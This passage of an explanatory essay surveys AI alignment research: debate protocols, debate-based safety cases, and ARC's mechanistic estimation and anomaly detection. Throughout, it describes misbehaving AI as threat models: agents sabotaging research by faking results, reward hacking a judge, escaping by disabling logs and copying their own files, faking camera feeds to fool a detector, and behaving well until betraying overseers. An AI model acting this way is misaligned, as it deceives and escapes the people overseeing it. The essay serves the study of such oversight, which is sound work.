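For example, suppose that two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, a single error overturns the majority and ρ is 50. For a proof with 99 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 99.

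The theorem shows that honest play earns a positive average reward against any strategy Bob uses, provided Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and find a stable way to divide the argument. It also shows that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low if she often answers wrongly. This second result doesn't require stability. When the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects true claims along with false ones, so it loses usefulness rather than safety.

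Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's computation as comparable to Alice's, but the bound they prove includes a factor of *q* × 2^(3*q*), which is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten. A trained network might find good estimates with far less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The guarantee against dishonesty also holds only on average over questions. Alice could still win with a false answer on a few of them, which a worst-case requirement is meant to rule out. In July 2026 the team published a revision that corrected an error in the definition of stability and in the main theorem.

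### A guarantee for every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that removes the averaging. Alice divides a claim into subclaims and states whether each one is true. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

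In the drug example, Bob picks one of the studies that Alice calls favourable. If Alice is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of those studies must be wrong, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking a wrong one without knowing which they are. Over *d* levels of argument, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 repetitions would catch the lie with 99% probability. If each claim depended on 99 others, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion human judgements.

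This holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In the 2025 protocol, Bob's strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, and Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable without that dependence.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking people questions. To be right 99% of the time in the example above, any such protocol needs at least about 1,000 judgements. If all 99 subclaims must be true at every level, it needs more than nine billion. Better debate rules therefore can't make it practical to check long arguments in which every step matters, unless researchers can make a further assumption about how people judge. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead supply proofs for a computer to check.

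Removing the second debater doesn't remove the need for stability either. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful. They replace the opponent with cryptographic checks on a single model. One of their methods works if changing a small fraction ε of the human answers wouldn't change the conclusion, and it needs a number of judgements proportional to 1/ε. Its guarantee holds only against cheating models with limited computation. Another method requires the human judgement or database to have a particular algebraic structure, which nobody has shown that human judgement has.

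All these protocols treat human answers as the standard of truth, at least on average. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for people making mistakes when they carry out a check, but its guarantees depend on how often they do and how often a check passes a false claim. Developers would have to supply both rates for each application. A model trying to exploit the protocol would look for the questions on which people do worst.

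### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what a safety case would need if a developer relied on debate. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, perhaps by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The developer has to show that:

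1. training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible;
2. an agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases;
3. continued training keeps this share small while the agent is in use;
4. this few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The theorems mainly support the second claim. The first needs what Buhl and her co-authors call exploration guarantees. A model learns from the strategies it tries, so it could preserve a dishonest habit by not trying the honest arguments that would earn more reward. Training would then converge without reaching the honest strategy described in the theorems. The researchers suggest several ways to detect this, such as training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed and checking whether Alice's reward falls, but they don't yet know how to obtain a robust guarantee.

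The fourth claim assumes low stakes. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions and gets 1% of them wrong. The sketch cautiously treats each error as the most damaging one the agent could choose. These ten errors may be harmless if convincing sabotage takes 50 coordinated actions, but not if it takes three.

Even with low stakes, an imperfect training objective can stop the loss per decision from shrinking towards zero. In the earlier example, with at most $1 at risk per decision, the total loss was at most about $10,000 over a million decisions and $100,000 over 100 million. If debate misses errors in 1% of decisions, those errors can add another $10,000 over a million decisions and $1 million over 100 million.

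When stakes are high, the third claim fails along with the fourth, because retraining after an error would come too late. Buhl and colleagues hope to use debate to screen many possible actions before the agent takes one, or to find situations in which a model would behave badly. They are far from confident in either idea, and they concluded that the whole argument "is not strong with current techniques".

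*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules honestly and still use the transcript to disclose information it should not. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI developers tend to use alignment safety cases to justify a system they have already built, whereas engineers in established industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

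### Do real models learn to debate honestly?

The best evidence about training comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained a large, capable model on difficult mathematics problems with another language model as a fixed judge. In ordinary training of this kind, the model can learn to win the judge's approval without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. Debate reduced reward hacking and, at its best, recovered 45% of the performance gap between weak and ideal supervision. The benefit lasted for many training steps. With an even weaker judge, the model trained without debate quickly learned to exploit it, but the debaters did not.

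The result depended on the details of the game. In early runs without word limits, Bob's criticisms grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. Both debaters were responding to their rewards as intended, but the judge did not reward the truth. A stability theorem does not rule out this failure, because it assumes that the final judgements are sound.

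AI judges would save a great deal of human time, but they may not benefit from debate as people do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference and also describes work by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy while the debaters learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to AI judges, at least for producing training rewards, but it also cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the overseen model grew stronger. A method that works with today's gap in ability may therefore fail with a larger one.

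Theorems now prove that debate is sound against a dishonest debater on every question, provided the arguments are stable and people judge them correctly. The case for competitiveness is weaker, because the theorems compare the computation the honest debater needs with the size of a human-checkable argument or with the other debater's computation, never with what a model trained without debate would need. They also don't establish that training will find the honest strategy, or that a model will keep to it when one mistake would be irreversible. For now, developers can only test whether these two things hold on samples, which gives them average-case evidence.

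## Can the chance of a rare catastrophe be estimated without waiting for one?

Sampling gives only average-case evidence, so ARC is trying to estimate the chance of rare catastrophes from a model's internal structure, using about as much compute as ordinary testing. It then aims to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. If this works, the estimate would cover dangers that no test had triggered, and the method would need little enough compute to stay competitive.

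### A detector, an adversary and an estimate

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple scheme. Let *M* be the model, which turns an input *x* into an output. Developers build a catastrophe detector, *C*, which returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The detector might be a group of AI systems that carefully investigate whether the model is doing anything suspicious. The chance of catastrophe is then

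E[*C*(*M*(*x*))], for *x* drawn from *D*

where *D* is a distribution of inputs. An adversary adjusts *D* to raise this chance, while training adjusts *M* to lower it.

The scheme has much in common with relaxed adversarial training, because the adversary searches over kinds of situation, including some that nobody can produce.

The scheme has two serious weaknesses. A model that is smarter than the detector may fool it. Even if the detector were perfect, developers would still have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which they can't do by sampling when catastrophes are rare.

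ARC gives an example in which the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent, so the chance of catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples, or about 32,000 years on a computer that tested a million inputs a second. Someone who knew that the detector required these three independent conditions could estimate the probability of each separately and multiply the results, which would take about 3 million samples, or three seconds on the same computer.

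The shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. Suppose a catastrophe requires the model to disable a log, copy its own files and get past a firewall, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. If the three always happen together, because the model does all of them whenever it tries to escape, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than if they were independent. Measuring each condition separately would not distinguish the two cases, because the individual probabilities are the same in both. The difficult part is therefore working out from the model's internals how the conditions are related.

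In a real network, these relations will probably be too complicated for anyone to follow, but ARC doesn't need people to understand them. It wants an explanation in a formal language, perhaps as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, and an algorithm that turns this explanation into an estimate. Most other research on the insides of networks aims to give people a partial understanding.

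### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC stated its hope as a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Roughly, if researchers can estimate something about a network by running it on random samples, they can estimate it at least as well, in the same time, by analysing the network's structure.

Write *M*_θ for a network with parameters θ, now counting the detector as part of the network. Its input has two parts, a context *c*, which picks out a question about the network, and a random part *x*. For a given *c*, let μ(*c*) be the network's average output over all *x*, and σ²(*c*) the variance of that output. The principle claims that every network architecture has an estimator *G*, and that for every setting of θ there is an explanation π that lets *G* meet the following limits for every tolerance ε:

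| Quantity | Limit | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Length of π | O(length of θ) | The explanation is not much larger than the network |
| Running time of *G* | O(Time(*M*_θ) / ε²) | The estimate takes about as long as running the network on 1/ε² samples |
| Error of *G* | E[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − μ(*c*))²] ≤ ε² E[σ²(*c*)], averaging over random *c* | The error is no larger than those samples would give |

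For example, a tolerance of 0.01 allows enough time to run the network 10,000 times. If the network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, σ² is 0.25, and the typical error can be at most 0.01 × 0.5, or half a percentage point.

The context *c* prevents π from being just the correct answer for *G* to copy. Because π can't depend on *c*, it has to be useful for many different questions about the same network.

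*G* must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this term, but illustrates it with a network that takes *n* yes-or-no inputs. A simple analysis of the network's structure suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible input combinations and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator has to give 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 when *n* is 20, because it has found 100 ones and no structural reason why the other combinations should give the same result. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation for this exists, but the estimator can't give an estimate of 1 without that explanation.

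Refusing to generalize from a sample makes more sense for a model that may be behaving well only because people are watching than it does for an opinion poll. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) applies the same rule to the parts of a network. If two neurons are active together on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that they usually are. It may choose at random which inputs or neurons to examine, as long as it assumes nothing about the rest.

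### Why would structure be as good as samples?

ARC argues that if a network's average output differs from a simple estimate by more than chance would allow, something in its structure must be responsible and can be identified in an explanation. For example, suppose a small circuit outputs 1 when both (*x*₁ and *x*₂) and (*x*₂ and *x*₃) are true. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives an estimate of 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because both brackets use *x*₂. With an explanation that includes this shared input, we can correct the estimate without running the circuit.

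Some differences have no deeper cause. Suppose a circuit has 100 yes-or-no inputs but uses only the first ten, and by luck it outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to distinguish this from 50%. If the explanation includes the fact that only ten inputs matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer.

If it has time for only 512 of them, it has to treat the rest as 50/50. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 for 512 random samples. Because using structure sometimes only halves the error, ARC conjectures that such a method can match sampling, not that it can beat it by a wide margin.

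But matching sampling isn't enough for the original scheme. In the example with three conditions, the variance of the detector's output is about 10⁻¹⁸. With a budget of 3 million samples, the principle allows a typical error of about 6 × 10⁻¹³, more than half a million times the probability that developers want to know. An estimate of 0 would be well within that limit. The same is true whenever the probability of a catastrophe is much smaller than 1 divided by the number of samples. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better on trained networks, because they have much more structure it can use. The scheme depends on this expectation, which is a stronger claim than the principle.

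The principle also averages the error over random contexts. ARC accepts that no estimator could be accurate for every context, since a context could contain an arbitrary computer program. Developers' questions about catastrophe aren't chosen at random, so they may have to supply extra explanation for those questions.

### Explaining a network while it learns

The principle only claims that a good explanation exists, and developers would also have to find it. ARC therefore has a second version, "train and explain". Let *T* be a training algorithm that turns a random seed *s* into parameters θ. The conjecture is that every such algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm, *E*, which turns the same seed into an explanation π, with

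Time(*E*) ≤ O(Time(*T*))

The explaining algorithm would run alongside training and add to π each time the network learned something new. ARC thinks the algorithm has to run during training because the finished network might be too obfuscated to analyse.

This could also help with a problem that iterated amplification couldn't solve, where a network learns facts that its overseers can't rediscover with reasonable effort. If a model learns that a certain chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, the explanation includes that fact too. An estimate based on the explanation can then account for a plan that uses the chemical, even if no person knows the chemical's effects.

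If finding π takes as long as finding θ, the alignment tax is 100%, which ARC calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". A tax that stayed at 100% would fail Christiano's 2017 test, which requires a falling share. The formal limit ignores constant factors, so even an explanation that took 50 times as long to find as training would satisfy it. Producing the estimates would take further computation, and adversarial training could need a great many of them. Most of this extra computation would happen during training, though. ARC expects developers to use the estimator to align an ordinary network and then deploy that network, which would run as fast as before.

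The train-and-explain version also weakens the guarantee. The original principle covers every setting of the parameters, while this version averages the error over random seeds, so a method could satisfy it and still be badly wrong about a rare training run that produced a dangerous model.

### Results on random networks

ARC began with problems in which nothing has been trained, so no explanation is needed. In one, several random vectors each cut space in half, and the task is to estimate the share of all directions that lies on the positive side of every vector. This share equals how often a network with one layer outputs only zeros. Multiplying together a half for each vector gives a first guess, but it ignores the angles between the vectors. For two vectors 60 degrees apart, this guess is a quarter, while the true share is a third.

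ARC's algorithm adds one vector at a time and keeps a polynomial that approximates the region defined by the vectors added so far. It matches sampling in theory and in practice. The same approach estimates how often random logical formulas are true, and the permanent of a random matrix (a quantity like the determinant but without the minus signs). ARC describes these problems as expectations of random products. In the vector problem, each vector contributes a factor of 1 or 0, and the answer is the average of the product of these factors.

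ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the most important result so far. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually replaces negative results with zero. ARC gave such networks random weights and tried to estimate their average output without running them. Its method, cumulant propagation, starts from the known input distribution and calculates each layer's summary statistics from the previous layer's. These are the means, variances and correlations, followed by more complicated relations among three or more neurons.

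For a network with *n* neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². ARC's method reaches a similar error in time proportional to *n*/ε² if the network is wide enough for its depth. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its best algorithms outperformed sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same accuracy. They often took longer to run, though, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise the code.

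A million samples are nearly useless for estimating the chance of an event much rarer than one in a million. With about the same amount of arithmetic, ARC's method could be enough to estimate a chance of one in 100 million. In experiments, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than one in the number of samples, with an error of less than 30%. But the rare events in these experiments were only extreme outputs from untrained networks, so developers can't tell from the results how well the method would find a hidden plan.

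ARC also trained one network to imitate another by minimising a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them, instead of the difference measured on samples. This worked, but no better than ordinary training. The result shows that developers can train a network to minimise such an estimate, as the scheme requires. Ordinary training may never sample a rare, dangerous event, but training on an estimate that included the event could make it less likely.

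### Deeper networks and the estimation challenge

The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which invited outsiders to find more accurate ways to estimate the average outputs of random MLPs within a fixed computing budget. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but the organisers expected the best one to be mechanistic.

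Phase 1 used networks 32 layers deep and 256 neurons wide. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant's survey of the published entries, gives some reasons. The gain from ARC's method with third-order statistics fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. Small errors in the estimated means didn't fade from layer to layer, so they built up with depth. Adding fourth-order statistics used up 61.5 gigabytes of memory at only 16 layers. The survey couldn't cover the very best entries because their makers had published nothing.

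This is a setback, because random networks were supposed to be the easy case. It doesn't refute the principle, which is only that a good estimator exists. ARC still expected cumulant propagation to win in the long run, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026). Activity in deeper layers varies along fewer and fewer directions, and ARC hopes to save computation by tracking those directions closely and the others roughly.

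The organisers made the networks in Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make methods like ARC's more competitive. A win for a mechanistic method in that phase would therefore be weaker evidence for ARC's approach than a win in Phase 1 would have been.

### What nobody can explain in a tiny network

Trained networks are harder to analyze than random ones. ARC currently approximates the activity in each layer with a bell curve, then corrects for the simplest departures from it. Training can make much more complicated departures important, and an explanation would have to specify which ones to track. ARC compares the task to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step, which is still missing, is a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

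By late 2025 ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final set of weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type for networks in general. It adds that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

ARC tests its progress on AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained networks. One of them, with 432 parameters, finds the second-largest of ten numbers with about 95.3% accuracy. Anyone can measure this accuracy quickly by running the network. The challenge is to derive it from the weights, without assuming that unseen lists resemble the ones already tried. A description such as "it keeps track of the two largest numbers so far" may be roughly right, but it doesn't predict an error rate of 4.7%.

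In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, ARC said that it couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks, that it didn't think any existing approach to mechanistic interpretability could either, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. One reader replied that a private software tool had already solved the problem, and gave an accuracy that matched the sampled figure to six decimal places. But a sampled figure has random error, so an exact match suggests that the tool may have sorted the same sampled mistakes into categories instead of predicting how many there would be.

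ARC wants to explain everything a network has learned, a much stricter aim than finding the main parts of its algorithm. A rough account that covers 99% of the behaviour could easily leave out the part that causes a catastrophe.

### Good results for the wrong reasons

Even an excellent estimator would only estimate how often the detector flags a catastrophe. If a model can cause a catastrophe without the detector flagging it, training the model to lower the estimate may teach it to do so. ARC proposes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether an output looks safe for the usual reason.

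In the story of the diamond in the vault, ARC would build an explanation of why the cameras show the diamond throughout training, which is that the diamond is there. If the AI later faked the video, that explanation would no longer fit. Let *A*(*x*) equal 1 when the detector reports no catastrophe for an unusual reason, and 0 otherwise. Training would then minimise

E[max{*C*(*M*(*x*)), *A*(*x*)}]

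so that fooling the detector would count as badly as being caught by it. ARC would still need a detector strong enough that the model could fool it only by deliberately working out how.

David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC from 2023 to January 2025, examined this plan in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. He doubts that anyone can distinguish tampering from harmless surprises. For example, a robber might attack with tiny flying robots, which never appeared in training, and the AI might build its own robots to stop them. The diamond would be safe, but for a reason the explanation doesn't cover. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in outlandish cases like this one, while Matolcsi thought a new kind of drill might be enough to cause one. Nobody could settle the disagreement because no working algorithm existed.

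The opposite error is also possible. A model that always does whatever will gain it the most power in the long run may behave well in training and later betray its overseers for the same reason. A definition of "the usual reason" that is broad enough to include ordinary surprises may also include the betrayal.

ARC hoped to tell these cases apart because tampering is fragile. Suppose someone undid half of the AI's actions. If the AI had been honestly guarding the diamond, the diamond might be stolen, but all the cameras would still agree. If the AI had faked the video, one camera might show the diamond and another an empty vault. Matolcsi liked the idea but found a case where it fails. If a robber is also attacking the cameras and the AI is defending them, undoing half the AI's work leaves some cameras exposed, and an honest AI looks as if it faked the video. ARC had no answer to this case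 when he wrote.

Matolcsi was also pessimistic about an easier version of the problem, in which developers have a slow model they trust and want to know when a faster one would disagree with it. For example, the slow model might choose chess moves by searching every possible continuation, and the fast one might be a neural network that usually picks the same moves. He couldn't imagine how anyone would match the network's activity to parts of that search.

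*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and says it is now "mostly on the back burner". Its author can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Without it, ARC could still estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. As ARC explained in the comments under *Returning to ARC*, this estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model could also hide the takeover from the investigation. Good estimates of this kind would be a large improvement on present methods, but they would still leave out any harm that no investigation could reveal.

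### What should count as explained?

Matolcsi raised a more basic objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), which is that some regularities have no useful explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because those words occur together in its training data, and an estimator has to accept this as a brute fact. But an estimator that can accept brute facts might also accept that the model always behaves nicely when people ask it to, and it would then miss the deception that ARC wants to find.

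At the time, ARC hoped to find a measure of explanation quality that would determine how much of an explanation's limited space to give each regularity. Matolcsi thought this was crucial and extremely hard, and that nobody knew how to do it. Training solves a similar problem for ordinary networks, which learn to memorise some facts and derive others, but it only has to produce accurate predictions. ARC's method would also have to explain any scheming, which may not affect accuracy, without wasting space on countless other details that don't affect accuracy either.

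After returning to ARC in 2026, Christiano replied that its position had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system, and accepts facts without explanation only when they concern data from the outside world. In chess, for example, it had once expected to take it as given that a queen is worth nine pawns. It now thinks an estimator should be able to work out from the rules and the programs involved that a particular player is, say, 96.2% less likely to win after losing its queen. The estimate should also be more accurate than one made by playing out a set of games. The explanation has to contain everything the network has learned, while the estimator handles the remaining detail, which has no pattern, by computing for longer. ARC therefore no longer needs to choose which computational facts deserve an explanation.

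ARC would prefer the simplest facts about the world that account for the data. Linking "Obama" to "Barack", for example, takes only a tiny part of a network. But the claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts would be unlikely to adopt it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives another reason to treat facts about the world differently from claims about the model. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so ARC is willing to estimate it from data. Training has strongly shaped the model to look good to people, but apart from any data that attackers have poisoned, the world hasn't been shaped to deceive them.

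These answers make the goal clearer but harder to reach. If ARC fails to explain a chess program, it can no longer say that the unexplained part was a brute fact. The treatment of real-world data is still mostly a plan, and ARC has yet to decide which facts about the data to include. A colleague who answered Matolcsi in 2025 was most worried about false alarms, noise obscuring very small estimates, and brute facts. The work on random networks gives some evidence that small estimates are possible, and Christiano's reply addresses brute facts at length, but ARC has published no comparable progress on false alarms.

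Matolcsi also asked what happens if an AI does its job by hiring people or building another AI, since an explanation of the first AI doesn't show what those people or the new AI will do. Christiano agreed that ARC can't guarantee the behaviour of every later system. He hopes to give AIs that do research the same alignment techniques as human researchers. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to judge it.

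### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano rests the plan on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. When simulated billiard balls collect on one side of a table, or a search algorithm succeeds far more often than expected, people have nearly always worked out why eventually. Nobody can yet do this for a large neural network. Researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but they can't predict the rate by analysing how the model works. Christiano thinks such networks differ from other computations only in being far more complex, and he considers this bet very likely to succeed.

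Christiano is much less confident that explanations can be found efficiently. Mathematicians find interesting patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated patterns, so perhaps it can also find the explanations, using not much more compute than training does. He puts the chance of this below 50%. The history of mathematics is better evidence that explanations exist than that they are easy to find, since people have sometimes noticed a pattern a century or more before anyone could explain it.

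Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC would need an automatic and efficient way to explain trained models, including those trained on real-world data, and the explanations would have to answer questions about behaviour that no feasible amount of sampling could settle. Counting some smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks few other projects of a similar size offer as much.

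If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out between February and August 2027, 6 to 12 months after his August 2026 post. Part of the test is competitiveness, and ARC says it is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training. For example, if explaining a network took ten times as long as training it at one size and a hundred times as long at the next size up, ARC would be ready to drop the method, however well it worked on small networks.

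## Does asking for both make the problem unsolvable?

If ARC gives up in 2027, people may conclude that it is impossible for a method to be both competitive and worst-case robust. "Impossible" could mean at least three things here, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No method meets both demands for every possible model | A proof that some family of models defeats every affordable method | One fully general method |
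| No method meets both demands for the models that training produces | The same, plus evidence that training produces such models | A method that works on trained models |
| Nobody will find a method in time | Dangerous AI arriving before a method does | A method arriving first |

The claim about every possible model is easier to prove than the one about trained models, because a theorist can use artificial examples that no training run would produce. The claim about time could be true even if a good method exists.

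### Christiano's odds

In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed there was a 25 to 50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story. He said the estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", which he thought could justify a gamble but not confidence. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experiments would matter.

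Some of his optimism came from his own progress on a project that had seemed much harder ten years earlier. Since then he had come to believe that people could evaluate an AI's actions instead of their outcomes, that AI assistants could help build up superhuman judgement, and that imitative generalization might fix the biggest remaining weakness of amplification. This progress is fairly weak evidence that the problem can be solved, since people can make years of progress on parts of a problem that has no solution. The same text includes his story of how the simplest versions of imitative generalization could fail.

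His more general reason is that he thinks people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or work out clearly why they can't. He regards alignment in practice as a messy engineering problem, but worst-case alignment as more like a theory problem. Worst-case alignment could turn out to be as hard as P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That question is still open, but mathematicians have proved results about why it is so hard to settle.

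The record probably makes the odds look better than they are. As Christiano remarks, academics tend to choose problems they have some hope of solving, while he chose this one because it matters. He also admits that the problem is extremely imprecise, since nobody has defined a plausible failure story or listed the facts about the world that a method may rely on. He doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless, because modern cryptography was similarly imprecise at first. Its founders told stories about how someone might learn part of a secret, and gradually arrived at exact definitions of security.

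Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, wrote in the comments that this comparison had made him much more pessimistic, because systems with security proofs still get broken, and asked why it hadn't affected Christiano the same way. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on such systems quite easily, including attacks the proofs don't rule out, and that the main obstacle is that people don't care enough about security to prioritise it. He said he might become more pessimistic if he studied cases where the analysis had failed in subtle and surprising ways. His answer supports the case that a sound method exists, but is less encouraging about whether companies would use one properly, because a developer in a hurry also has other priorities.

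Christiano's last general reason is that modern machine learning relies mostly on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at larger scales. Alignment might therefore have a simple solution too. But this may be another case of judging only by successes, since researchers hear much less about simple algorithms that looked good on paper and then failed.

### Default result or avoidable mistake?

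Christiano also has a strong intuition that if he had written some code and it was now searching for ingenious ways to kill him, something would have gone extremely wrong in a way he could have prevented. In an earlier version of his text, he called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found this description bizarre. He wrote that he and Christiano agreed that such behaviour is the default result of optimising for almost anything, such as paperclips. He worried that newcomers would think it happens only if someone adds unusual code, when training a giant model to get high scores from human raters might be enough. He compared it to a common security bug, except that nobody yet knows how to write code that avoids it.

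Christiano reworded *My research methodology* and replied with his comparison to a malicious compressed file that leaks a user's keystrokes. Harm is the default there too if programmers take no precautions. But he rejected the inference that if harm is "the default result of optimising for almost anything", it is also the default result of people's attempts to build useful AI.

Another reader made the same distinction with bridges, arguing that most possible designs would collapse at once but that it is usually right to bet that a real bridge will stay up. Yudkowsky answered that this bet depends on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stands, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI.

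The compressed file example supports Christiano's point that the harmful behaviour is no part of the task. It is less helpful for judging whether preventing that behaviour would make a model less competitive. A programmer writes every step of an unzipping program and can block its network access without making it worse at unzipping files. But nobody writes the steps of a neural network, and a malign model does harm with the same abilities that make it useful, such as planning and predicting what people will do. Christiano similarly concedes that being so different from the intended behaviour makes a failure possible, but not necessarily easy, to rule out.

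One reader objected that "preventable" also describes the death of someone who pulls the pin from a grenade and sits on it. Christiano meant that developers could prevent the failure without giving up on AI, and that this doesn't seem to depend on what experiments reveal about neural networks. Much of his case rests on this intuition, which is hard to test for that reason.

Evidence since 2021 has mostly favoured Yudkowsky on what happens by default. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but the resulting model may still pursue reward and try harder to avoid the penalty. He thinks this has come to look more likely in recent years. But these systems come from training methods he had already rejected because they could fail in the worst case, so their behaviour doesn't show that every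 method must fail.

### Programs that nobody can read

Cryptography gives a more definite argument for impossibility. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to rewrite any program so that nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can learn more from its code than from running it. Suppose someone uses it to rewrite a network that behaves well except when it sees a very rare trigger. Tests will almost certainly miss the trigger, and reading the code will reveal no more than testing. An inspector with unlimited time could try every input, and one who accepted some risk could rely on ordinary tests. The argument therefore applies only to inspectors who need near-certainty within a realistic amount of computing time, as the combined standard requires.

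ARC has proved a formal version for backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on certain inputs. If this kind of obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size. Defence is possible for some simpler kinds of model, such as decision trees of limited size, and can even be easier than learning the model from examples. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* cautions that such results are only as relevant to deceptive AI as the analogy is strong. One weakness of the analogy is that an attacker designs a backdoor to be hard to find, while training has no such designer. (Obfuscated arguments in debate are a separate problem, because there the hidden thing is a flaw in the reasoning.)

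ARC's answer is to track a network's structure as it forms during training. Obfuscated code is unreadable to someone who receives only the finished version, but anyone who watched a programmer write the original and then scramble it would know what it does. ARC's explaining algorithm would similarly track a network through training and pass what it records to the estimator as advice. ARC thinks that extracting everything a model has learned would be completely infeasible from the finished weights but is probably possible from the training process.

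ARC's example of a compact description is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any training data. In principle, a very short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce the network, but running it takes as long as the original training. Useful advice might therefore consist of a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. ARC suspects a deep connection between describing a network this way and watching it train, but doesn't fully understand it.

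Watching the training gets around the cryptographic argument only for people who can do it. A company that downloads a finished model has no record of how the model formed. Even with a full record, ARC's approach relies on an unproved conjecture that explaining a network takes about as much computation as training it.

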